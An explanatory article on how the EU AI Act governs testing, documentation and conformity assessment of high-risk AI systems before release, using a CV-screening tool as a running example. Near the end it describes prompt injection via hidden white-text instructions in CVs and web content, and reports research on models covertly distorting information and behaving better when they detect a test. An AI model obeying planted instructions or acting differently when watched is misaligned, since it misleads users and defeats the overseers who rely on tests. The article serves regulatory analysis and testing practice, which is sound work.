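# Testing and conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems before release under the EU AI Act

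## How the AI Act controls high-risk systems before release

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply on different dates up to August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, imposes disclosure duties on some systems, and leaves most software alone. High-risk AI systems rank just below the banned practices. A company may sell them in the EU, but it must first test them, document them and show that they meet a set of legal requirements. The procedure for showing this is called conformity assessment.

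The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, explains the rules by noting that often nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was treated unfairly. Checks before release make the company that built the system responsible for finding this out while it can still change the design. The checks also produce extensive evidence, such as test results and descriptions of training data. Since the first draft in 2021, the plan has been for most of this evidence to stay with the company and the authorities, although the law also aims for transparency.

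### A procedure borrowed from product safety

The AI Act takes this procedure from the New Legislative Framework, the common scheme behind EU law on toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. Under that scheme, the legislature sets only essential requirements, which state the results a product must achieve but not how to achieve them. European standards bodies then write the technical details at the Commission's request. Once the reference to such a harmonised standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer or an outside body assesses the product, the manufacturer signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark, and the product can then circulate throughout the EU.

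The assessment procedure in a product's sectoral law determines how much outside scrutiny the product gets. A 2008 decision gives the legislature eight "modules" to choose from, lettered A to H, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise. Module A leaves the assessment to the manufacturer. The Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on EU product rules, describes this module as suitable for simple products that pose little risk to the public. In module B, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task, examines the design, and a second module covers production. Under modules G and H, a notified body takes part in both the design and production stages.

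The AI Act departs from that advice. Most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product go through internal control, an assessment by the provider alone that closely resembles module A. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, confirms that outside assessment of such systems currently concerns only biometric ones. Software that decides who gets a job interview, for example, is classed as high-risk but goes through a procedure much like the one product law reserves for its simplest goods.

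The essential requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their wording is deliberately open, in line with the product-safety model. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the amended text, Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure, and Article 10 requires data sets that are "sufficiently representative". Engineers know how to measure the carbon monoxide a boiler gives off, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. The legislature evidently knew that even accuracy and robustness were hard to measure, since Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage work on benchmarks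 and measurement methods. The AI Act therefore relies on standards more heavily than most product laws do, and in areas where standards bodies have less to build on.

### The actors

Most duties fall on the provider. This is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere in the world and need not charge for the system. "Putting into service" includes first use by the developer, so a company that builds a hiring tool for its own personnel department is a provider. The deployer is whoever uses the system in professional work, such as an employer that buys the tool. Importers and distributors come between the provider and the deployer in the supply chain.

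According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a deployer or distributor can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a substantial modification to it, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Each member state has a notifying authority, which designates and monitors the notified bodies, and market surveillance authorities, which check and enforce compliance, mostly once systems are on the market. The AI Office, part of the Commission, replaces the national authorities for certain systems. For example, if a company trains a general-purpose model and also sells a hiring tool built on it, the AI Office supervises that tool. The amendment extended this to models and systems from different companies in the same group. It also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform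 or search engine. National authorities still supervise Annex I products and several sensitive fields, such as critical infrastructure, when the model and the system come from the same company or group.

### Two ways to become high-risk

Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider classifies the system itself, and authorities can challenge the result. Under the European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if the provider markets it as suitable for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk ones. Under the same guidelines, excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use.

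Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under that law. The European Commission gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. In some sectors, a manufacturer can avoid assessment by a notified body by applying harmonised standards in full, but the system remains high-risk.

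The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, toys and lifts. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, and the requirements are supposed to reach their manufacturers through sectoral rules. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in 2026 to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

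Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their use. Annex III lists these uses under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts CVs for recruitment is a standard example. The list is not based on product law, and most of it covers uses that could affect a person's rights and prospects. An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk.

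For products, whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on the term "safety component", which the 2026 amendment narrowed. Under the 2024 definition, a component counted if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a household gas appliance. Software that tunes combustion to save energy has no safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

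The European Parliament and Council considered the old definition unclear and feared that it would make the high-risk class too broad. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people's health and safety or to property. A new paragraph excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control, but another re-includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A product also no longer qualifies if it needs outside assessment only for an unrelated reason, such as radio interference.

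In practice, this change narrows the scope only modestly. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, written under the old definition, the Commission already interpreted "safety function" in the same way, and the gas appliance software would still be covered. The clearest gap is property damage. The paragraph that brings dangerous systems back into scope mentions only health and safety, so, read literally, an efficiency tool whose failure could wreck a building's equipment but hurt nobody may now fall outside it.

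### The sequence from classification to monitoring

For a company that wants to sell CV-sorting software, the whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The provider fixes the intended purpose, finds recruitment in Annex III and classifies the system as high-risk.
2. It tests the system during development and in any event before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance.
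3. It draws up the technical documentation, a file whose minimum contents are in Annex IV, describing the system, its development and its tests. It also needs a quality management system: written policies and procedures for development, testing and monitoring.
4. It carries out the conformity assessment. For recruitment software the provider does this alone; for some other systems a notified body takes part.
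5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity.
6. It affixes the CE mark to the system or, where that is impossible, to the packaging or the accompanying documents.
7. It registers itself and the system in the EU database, part of which is public. This step applies to Annex III systems and not to AI in Annex I products.
8. After release it monitors how the system performs, reports serious incidents, and corrects or withdraws the system if it turns out not to comply.

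No public authority approves the recruitment software at any point in this sequence. The Act defines the CE mark as a marking by which the provider indicates conformity, so on such a system the mark is the provider's own statement and does not prove that anyone else has checked the system. The provider must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years and demonstrate conformity if one of them makes a reasoned request. The employer who buys the software receives the instructions for use, which must state its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This procedure does not give a rejected applicant access to the file or the test results.

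### Where testing takes place

A provider can test in its own laboratory, in a regulatory sandbox or in real-world conditions. The laboratory, which for software may be the provider's own computers, is the least regulated of these settings. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act's scope, even though the Act explicitly requires testing. The two provisions are consistent if the duty to test takes effect at release. On that reading, no authority supervises the laboratory tests, but a provider may not put the system on the market without adequate results.

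A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027.

Real-world testing means temporarily testing an unreleased system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. It involves real people or places, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover it. If the provider meets the Act's conditions, the test does not count as placing the system on the market, and the provider can gather evidence before completing the conformity assessment. The 2024 law allowed such tests outside sandboxes only for Annex III systems. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended them to Section A products and let member states also permit them for Section B products.

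### From the 2021 draft to the 2026 amendment

The Commission suggested an AI law in a White Paper in February 2020 and published a full draft in April 2021. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025) describes the negotiations that followed as difficult, with disagreements ranging from the law's scope to its enforcement. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. They reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, signed the law on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July.

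The 2021 draft already contained nearly the whole pre-market procedure. It set requirements on risk, data, documentation, logging, transparency, oversight and accuracy, and it required testing against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. It assigned most Annex III systems to internal control and some biometric ones to notified bodies. It also included the quality management system, the declaration of conformity, the CE mark, the database and the sandboxes.

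The Council and Parliament mostly made peripheral additions to this. The Council's position introduced real-world testing outside sandboxes and an exemption from the high-risk class for systems that play only a minor part in a decision. Parliament wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the final law requires certain deployers to carry out before they start using a system. Both institutions' proposals survived in altered form. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service timeline updated in October 2026, records that the negotiations also produced a chapter on general-purpose AI models. That chapter has its own duties and is separate from the conformity assessment of high-risk systems.

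The next revision came before the high-risk rules began to apply. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The final act cannot have been adopted on 29 May, the date given in the parliamentary timeline, because the Council of the European Union's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces a Parliament resolution of 16 June on the proposal.

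The amendment barely changed the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15, revising only those on data and technical documentation. It mainly changed how companies can comply. Companies somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized may now use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duty can be limited. The machinery change seems to have been added during the negotiations, since the final act's title mentions the Machinery Regulation and the title of the Commission's proposal did not.

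### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, which cover AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amendment that delayed them took effect six days before the earlier date.

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed mainly because the standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. They argue that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. The argument is persuasive for a law built on the product-safety model, because a provider without standards has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, without knowing whether the authorities will agree. But the delay also leaves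 the people whom these systems assess without the protection of the pre-market checks for sixteen more months.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system released before the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, once one unit has been lawfully released, later units of the same type and model are covered by the same exemption. A provider who launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling it without a conformity assessment as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

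## What a provider must test

A provider that releases a high-risk system once the rules apply needs evidence that the system meets Articles 9 to 15, and much of that evidence must come from tests. The Act specifies when the provider must test and what the tests must establish, but the provider chooses the measures and the pass marks. For example, the Act sets no numerical limit on how often a CV-screening tool may reject a qualified applicant, or on how much worse it may perform for one group than for another.

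### Tests as part of risk management

Article 9 makes testing part of a risk management system, which the provider runs for the whole life of the AI system. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. Testing helps the provider choose these measures. It must also ensure that the AI system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements for high-risk systems.

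Under Article 9(8), in Osborne Clarke's text, the provider must set the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" for its tests in advance. A metric is something the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the tool passes. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the term can naturally be read as a limit on a rate of success or error, preferably with an allowance for chance, since any test covers only a sample of the cases the system will meet. Setting both in advance prevents the provider from choosing a measure that favors its system after seeing the results. A lenient threshold can still meet the requirement if the provider set it before testing and can defend it as appropriate to the intended purpose.

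The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who makes this judgement. A provider that assesses its own system makes it itself. Every provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 17 also requires written procedures for tests before, during and after development, including how often to repeat them. The tests may take place in real-world conditions, under separate rules to protect the people involved.

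### Test data and bias

Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to tune the training process. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation to confirm that the system performs as expected before release. Independence matters because a model can do well on examples its developers used to adjust it and badly on new ones. If a provider tests a CV-screening tool, adjusts it and retests it on the same CVs, those CVs gradually become validation data, and the score can rise even if the tool performs no better on real applicants.

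The training, validation and testing data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must suit the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system, and the geographical and social setting in which they will use it. The provider must also examine where the data came from, how people labelled them and what it assumes they measure. If the provider of a hiring tool treats past hiring decisions as a record of who was qualified, for example, its test will reproduce any prejudice in the recruiters' choices.

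If the provider trains no model, the data quality criteria in Article 10 apply only to the testing data, under Article 10(6). Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* for a CV-screening system built on another company's language model. Their questions for the provider include how it chose the labels for its test CVs, who applied them, and whether the CVs represent the real context of use.

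The provider must look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act does not specify a fairness metric, and the European standard on bias is still a draft.

A provider that wants to know whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently has to know the ethnicity of the people in its test data. EU data protection law puts ethnicity in the "special categories" of personal data, together with health, religion and sexual orientation, and generally forbids companies to process them. Sex and age are outside these categories, so a comparison of men and women does not need special permission. For the special categories, Article 4a allows an exception where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The provider must still comply with ordinary data protection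 law and must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
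- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The 2024 law already had this exception, in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved it and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, but does not require them to look for bias. According to one of its recitals, deployers' actions can also cause bias, and the exception should apply early so that providers can correct their systems before the high-risk duties begin.

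Two of the conditions make checking harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents a provider from giving the labelled data to an outside laboratory. The provider must also delete the data after correcting the bias, so an authority that wants to repeat the test years later may find the scores but not the ethnic labels used to calculate them.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

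Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's request for standards defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The usual statistical measure, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide to this capability. The paper's example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a useless program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high.

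Two other metrics, recall and precision, measure different kinds of error. Recall is the share of real cases that the system finds, and precision is the share of its positive results that are correct. A provider that favours recall accepts more needless visits to the dermatologist so that the system misses fewer cancers. The provider can also combine the two metrics in one number, the F-score, but then a reader cannot tell which kind of error lowered the score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore lean towards reporting the metrics separately, although the provider then needs a threshold for each.

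A provider that sets a dermatology system's performance threshold by comparison with humans still has to decide whether to use an average dermatologist or the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's role, since a tool that replaces a specialist's check-up needs to perform better than one that helps a general practitioner decide whom to refer. Such cases suggest that uniform thresholds cannot work across all high-risk uses. This is a good reason for the Act's open wording, but that wording leaves each provider to justify its own threshold.

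Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that "robustness" means little until a provider states which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. The provider can then measure performance on normal inputs, disturb the inputs, measure again and compare the drop with a tolerance it has set. For a CV tool, it could submit the same CV with a different layout, typing errors or synonyms for the job titles. The right disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Some design choices that improve performance on clean data also make a model easier to attack, so a provider cannot always maximise both accuracy and robustness.

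Article 15 lists cyberattacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data or ready-made model components and crafting inputs that cause a mistake. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a white page telling a language model to rank their CV first. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight separate requirements in Article 15 and links them to hazards that include tampered data and feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs later become its inputs.

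### A worked example

Suppose a provider decides that its CV-screening tool must pass at least 80% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and that the lower end of each group's 95% confidence interval must also be above 80%. The share of qualified applicants who pass is called recall. Experienced recruiters select CVs from applicants they consider qualified, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. The tool passes 340 (85%) in group A and 150 (75%) in group B.

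Another sample of CVs would have produced slightly different rates, so the provider calculates an interval around each. If p is the measured rate and n the number of CVs, the usual approximation is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The tool succeeds for group A, where the margin is 3.5 percentage points and the interval runs from about 81.5% to 88.5%. It fails for group B, where the margin is 6 points and the interval runs from about 69% to 81%.

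Sample size alone can reverse the result for group A. If the provider had tested 100 CVs and the tool had passed 85, the rate would still be 85%, but the interval would run from 78% to 92% and the tool would fail. At that rate, the provider would need to test about 200 CVs for the tool to meet the threshold. Testing more CVs would not change the result for group B if its rate stayed at 75%, because the interval would narrow around a figure below 80%.

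The threshold matters just as much, as does the end of the interval to which the provider applies it:

| Rule fixed before the test | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of interval at least 80% | Succeeds (81.5%) | Fails (69%) |
| Lower end of interval at least 85% | Fails (81.5%) | Fails (69%) |
| Lower end of interval at least 65% | Succeeds (81.5%) | Succeeds (69%) |
| Measured rate at least 75% | Succeeds (85%) | Succeeds (75%) |
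| Upper end of interval at least 80% | Succeeds (88.5%) | Succeeds (81%) |

The last rule fails a tool only when the evidence of a shortfall is strong, which favors the provider when samples are small. Under that rule, a tool that passed only 13 of 20 qualified applicants in group B would succeed, because the interval would reach roughly 86%. The original rule counts uncertainty against the provider, which gives the provider a reason to run larger tests.

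The choice of metric can also change whether the tool meets the standard. Across both groups, the tool passes 490 of 600 qualified applicants, or 81.7%, so a provider that measured only the overall rate would report a result above 80%. Group B's rate is 88% of group A's, which satisfies a rule that the lower rate be at least four-fifths of the higher. But the gap between the groups is 10 points, with an interval of about 3 to 17, so the tool fails a rule that allows no detectable difference. None of these measures covers unqualified applicants. A tool that passed every CV would score 100% in both groups, so the provider also needs a measure such as precision.

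For a hiring tool, the provider chooses the metric, the threshold, the confidence level, the sample and the recruiters who decide which applicants are qualified. It has to justify the metrics in its technical documentation, and a market surveillance authority can dispute them later. For the few systems that need a notified body, that body can challenge them before release. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give accuracy figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", so the employer that buys the tool may never see them.

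### Testing human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

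There is no settled way to test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseers were trained and warned about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. The second is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool could plant wrong rejections among the results and count how many of them the recruiters reverse.

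Only the experiment measures whether oversight works. It also costs much more, requires expertise in studies with human participants, and may produce results that don't apply from one employer to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss overseers who have all the right training and still accept most of the tool's mistakes.

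The wording of Article 14 supports both approaches. A provider can argue that it only has to "enable" the overseers, and that good training material and a clear screen do this. But the article's first paragraph refers to systems that people can effectively oversee, and a checklist cannot measure whether oversight is effective.

### Attempts to turn the articles into tests

Software engineers struggled with abstract laws before the AI Act. According to *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), Kosenkov and colleagues surveyed research on regulatory compliance and found that 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named the abstractness of regulations. Several groups have since tried to break the Act down into steps a provider can carry out.

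*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, is the broadest attempt to turn the Act's duties into specific checks. It divides them into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities, drawing on standards, audit manuals and the scientific literature. It labels each activity either a test, which measures how the system behaves, or a control, which checks a procedure, a document or a safeguard. A count of the labels gives 13 tests and 53 controls. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, so the scheme includes no experiment of the kind Langer and colleagues describe. Robustness and accuracy have the most tests, five in total, including stress tests, simulated attacks and a check that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

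Buscemi and colleagues tried the scheme on software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Engineers ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with artificial data, and a person checked uncertain detections. The case shows that a provider can fill in the scheme for a real system. However, the published results give no detection rates, and several entries describe what Scania should do rather than what it has done, so the case does not show whether the scheme can tell a compliant system from a non-compliant one.

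Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on the narrower problem of screening CVs with a bought-in language model. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the required contents of the technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Many of the questions point to a concrete test. For example, a developer can remove one item at a time from a CV to see what drives the candidate's score, or submit invented applicants who differ in background to look for bias. Punzi and colleagues have not yet studied how well the questions work for providers in practice, and answering 488 questions is a lot of work for a small company.

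At the French bank BNP Paribas, engineers tested the systems, but managers without technical training approved them. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard, described in *VERA*, to present the test results to those managers. It relies on COMPL-AI, an unofficial interpretation of the Act by ETH Zurich and two partners that lists 18 technical requirements. Existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can measure 12 of them. The other six include explainability, environmental impact and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system). Explainability and corrigibility have no agreed technical definition, so the bank's reviewers assess them by hand. The dashboard also measures the energy that each test run consumes.

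The team ran four small language models from 2024 through tests for five of the 12 measurable requirements:

| Requirement | Range of scores across the four models (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 1.000 for all |
| Privacy | 0.728 for all |
| Capabilities | 0.700 to 0.800 |
| Toxicity | 0.596 to 0.750 |
| Resistance to cyberattack | 0.250 to 0.500 |

The privacy and robustness scores were the same for all four models, so they cannot be used to compare them. The privacy test scanned a set of invented banking documents instead of the models' answers. The software could not run the full robustness test and used a simpler substitute. Together the two scores contribute 34.6 points to the combined score out of 100 that the dashboard shows first. The models' combined scores ranged from 58.9 to 67.0, all below the "green" mark of 70. Quériaux and colleagues state that this mark is their own policy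 choice. With a mark of 65, three of the four models would have been green.

Ten bank employees, nearly all AI researchers, also answered factual questions about a set of results. They got 45% right using the raw files and 70% using the dashboard. But when asked how many benchmarks the evaluation included, they gave only three correct answers with the dashboard, compared with seven with the raw files. The study was small and all participants used the raw files first, but it suggests that a clear summary can make it harder to notice what nobody tested.

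Language models could take over some of the checking. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared ten models' compliance ratings with those of human experts who had read the same documentation. The weakest model agreed with the experts moderately well, scoring 0.624 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But some models tended to rate compliance higher than the experts did, and an error in that direction would let noncompliant systems through. The models judged only descriptions of systems, so their ratings cannot replace tests of the systems themselves.

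### What tests before release can miss

A test of ordinary size is likely to miss rare failures. If a tool badly misreads one CV in a thousand, a test with 600 CVs has a 55% chance of containing no such case. An employer group that receives 100,000 applications would have about 100 of them badly misread.

Conditions can also change after testing. A provider may test its tool on CVs from one country and one year, but the deployer may later advertise abroad, or applicants may start writing their CVs with language models. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, but a test before release can only cover changes the provider has thought of. Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge that the place of use can introduce disturbances that are hard to anticipate or measure. The scheme by Buscemi and colleagues includes checks for drift (gradual change in the incoming data)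 that the provider can continue after release.

The result also depends on how people work with the tool. In the worked example, the tool wrongly rejects 50 of the 200 qualified applicants in group B. If recruiters review all rejections and reinstate half of those 50, 175 applicants get through, a combined rate of 87.5%. Even the lower end of its interval, about 83%, meets the original threshold. If recruiters read only the shortlist, they reinstate nobody. The provider can recommend in its instructions that recruiters review all rejections, but it cannot test in advance what each employer will do.

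A provider that builds on a general-purpose model also has to deal with another company holding much of the relevant information. Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's developer owes such providers only a high-level description of the model, how it was made and where its data came from. The developer gives the AI Office and national authorities a fuller file on request, including training methods and the reasons for design choices. The provider of the CV tool is still responsible for the tool's conformity. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but as of November 2026 the AI Office had not published its voluntary model terms for such contracts.

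The provider can measure pass rates without knowing anything about the model's internals, since it needs only the CVs and the tool's decisions. However, it cannot easily confirm that its test CVs were absent from the model's training data, and any overlap would make the test less independent. If the developer updates the model after the test, the employer may be using a system that nobody has tested. Punzi and colleagues suggest version control, a fallback and repeat tests after each change.

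Errors can build up more in AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. Testing single steps would therefore overstate how reliably the agent completes whole tasks. Agents may also read emails or web pages in which somebody has planted instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets robustness under Article 15 as including the ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties try to get around the safeguards. A provider can test this with simulated attacks, but only those its testers can devise.

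Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly withholding or distorting information. After the training, the rate of such behaviour in tests of OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested, and they misbehaved less when they believed this. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. The same month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it suspected a test.

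Anthropic responded that developers need more realistic tests, while OpenAI argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that testers can notice when it mentions a possible test. These experiments studied deception by general-purpose models, not errors in hiring tools, but they matter for Article 9, which requires tests to ensure consistent performance. A system that behaved well only under test would breach that requirement, and a test that the system could recognise might not reveal the breach. A provider that builds a CV tool on such a model can reduce this risk by testing it with real past applications, where data protection law allows, and running them through the same software that the employer will use.

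## The technical file and what happens when the system changes

The provider puts its test results into the technical documentation, a file that it must complete before release and keep up to date. Article 11, as it now stands in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires the file to show that the system meets the requirements and to give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to check this. A manufacturer whose product also falls under a Section A law, such as the one on medical devices, keeps a single file for both laws.

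### What goes into the file

Annex IV sets the minimum contents in nine items. For a CV-screening tool, the provider would supply the following:

1. A general description. The provider gives its name, the version and the intended purpose, for example ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It describes the hardware and outside software the tool works with, the forms in which it sells the tool and the screen that recruiters see, and it includes the instructions for use.
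2. A detailed description of the tool's parts and development. This is by far the longest item and has eight parts of its own.
3. Information on performance and control. This includes accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of discrimination, oversight measures and, as appropriate, the input the tool needs, such as CVs in certain languages.
4. An explanation of why the performance metrics suit the tool, for example why the provider measured recall separately for each group.
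5. A detailed description of the risk management system.
6. The relevant changes the provider has made during the tool's life.
7. A list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. A provider that applied none must describe in detail how it met the requirements instead.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
9. The plan for monitoring the tool after release. The Commission must publish guidance on this plan, with an optional template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to recruitment software.

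Item 2 begins with the steps the provider took to build the tool, including any models it bought in and how it adapted them. The provider explains the system's logic, its main design choices and what the tool optimises for. For example, it has to state whether the tool looks for applicants who resemble past hires or predicts how long people will stay, and why it built the tool that way. The provider also describes the software architecture, the computing resources and, where relevant, the training data, including where the CVs came from, how it selected and cleaned them, and how people labelled them.

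The rest of item 2 covers human oversight, cybersecurity, changes planned in advance, and the tests. The provider describes its test data and metrics, including those for possible discrimination, and attaches the test logs and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible. The dates help an authority reconstruct events, but they don't prove that the provider set its thresholds before seeing the results. A dated test plan would be better evidence, but Annex IV does not expressly require one.

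Under item 3, the provider must put accuracy figures for specific groups in the technical file, even if it leaves them out of the instructions for use. The employer has no general right to read the file.

### Quality management, logs and retention

The technical file covers one AI system, while the quality management system covers the company. Article 17 lists thirteen elements of the quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and handling modifications, and a framework that assigns responsibility to managers and staff. The two sets of documents overlap in practice. For example, if a company procedure required the head of testing to approve every release, the file for the CV tool would contain the reports that person signed. European standards bodies are developing a separate standard for quality management.

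Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after release. The Act lists the minimum contents of the logs for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result, but it has no such list for recruitment software. A useful log for the CV tool would contain the version, the score it gave each applicant and any decision by a recruiter to override that score.

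Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years, and member states decide how these stay available if the provider goes bankrupt. Providers and deployers only have to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An authority investigating in 2031 why an applicant was rejected in 2028 could therefore read how the provider tested the tool, but might find no record of how the tool scored that applicant.

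### Facts that other companies hold

When a provider needs information about a model it bought in, it relies on the written agreement with the supplier that Article 25(4) requires. The 2026 amendment explicitly added AI models to the inputs these agreements must cover. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose AI models are exempt. A provider therefore needs no agreement for an open-source program that extracts text from PDFs, but it needs one for an openly licensed language model, even if it downloaded the model and has never dealt with the developer.

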